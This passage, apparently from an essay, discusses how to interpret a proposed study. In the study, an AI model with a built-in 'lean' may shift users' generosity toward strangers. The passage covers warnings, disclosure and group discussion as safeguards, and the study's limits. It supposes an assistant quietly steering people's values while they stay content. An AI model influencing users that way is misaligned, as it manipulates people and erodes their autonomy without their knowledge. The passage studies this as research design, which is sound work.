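Before the study starts, both sides should agree on what each possible result would mean. A gap of less than £3 after a year of weekly conversations would be strong evidence that people's judgement is sounder than Dai thinks, at least with current models. If a gap of £10 appeared among unwarned people but hardly at all among warned ones, that would support the reply that people can learn to resist. If the gap closed only among those who joined the discussions, individuals would be as vulnerable as Dai fears, but other people could correct them. If it closed as soon as participants learned about the lean, laws requiring disclosure might solve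 much of the problem.

The worst result for Dai's critics would be a £10 gap that lasted to the end despite the warning, the disclosure and the discussions, while both groups were happy with how they had changed. The critics could then no longer say that ordinary safeguards are enough for a willing user with an honest adviser.

Comparing users of the ordinary assistant with the group that has no assistant would show whether everyday use has an effect of its own. If the two groups ended up £5 apart, we couldn't tell from the study which was right, but we would know that a popular product was changing what people do for others.

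The study would leave much open. Its models would be two years old by the time it ended, so researchers would have to repeat it with newer ones to see whether the gap was growing. Participants who know that an assistant may lean are probably more careful than ordinary users, which would make the effect look too small, but the researchers would have built in a stronger lean than most assistants have, which would make it look too large. A two-year study also can't show what happens to children who grow up with such assistants, or whether a society could still change course after everyone had used the same one for decades.

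The study also would not show how much people ought to care about strangers. Someone who believes this question has no right answer could see a lasting gap as a difference between two acceptable ways to live. They would still have to decide whether the company supplying the assistant should choose between them.
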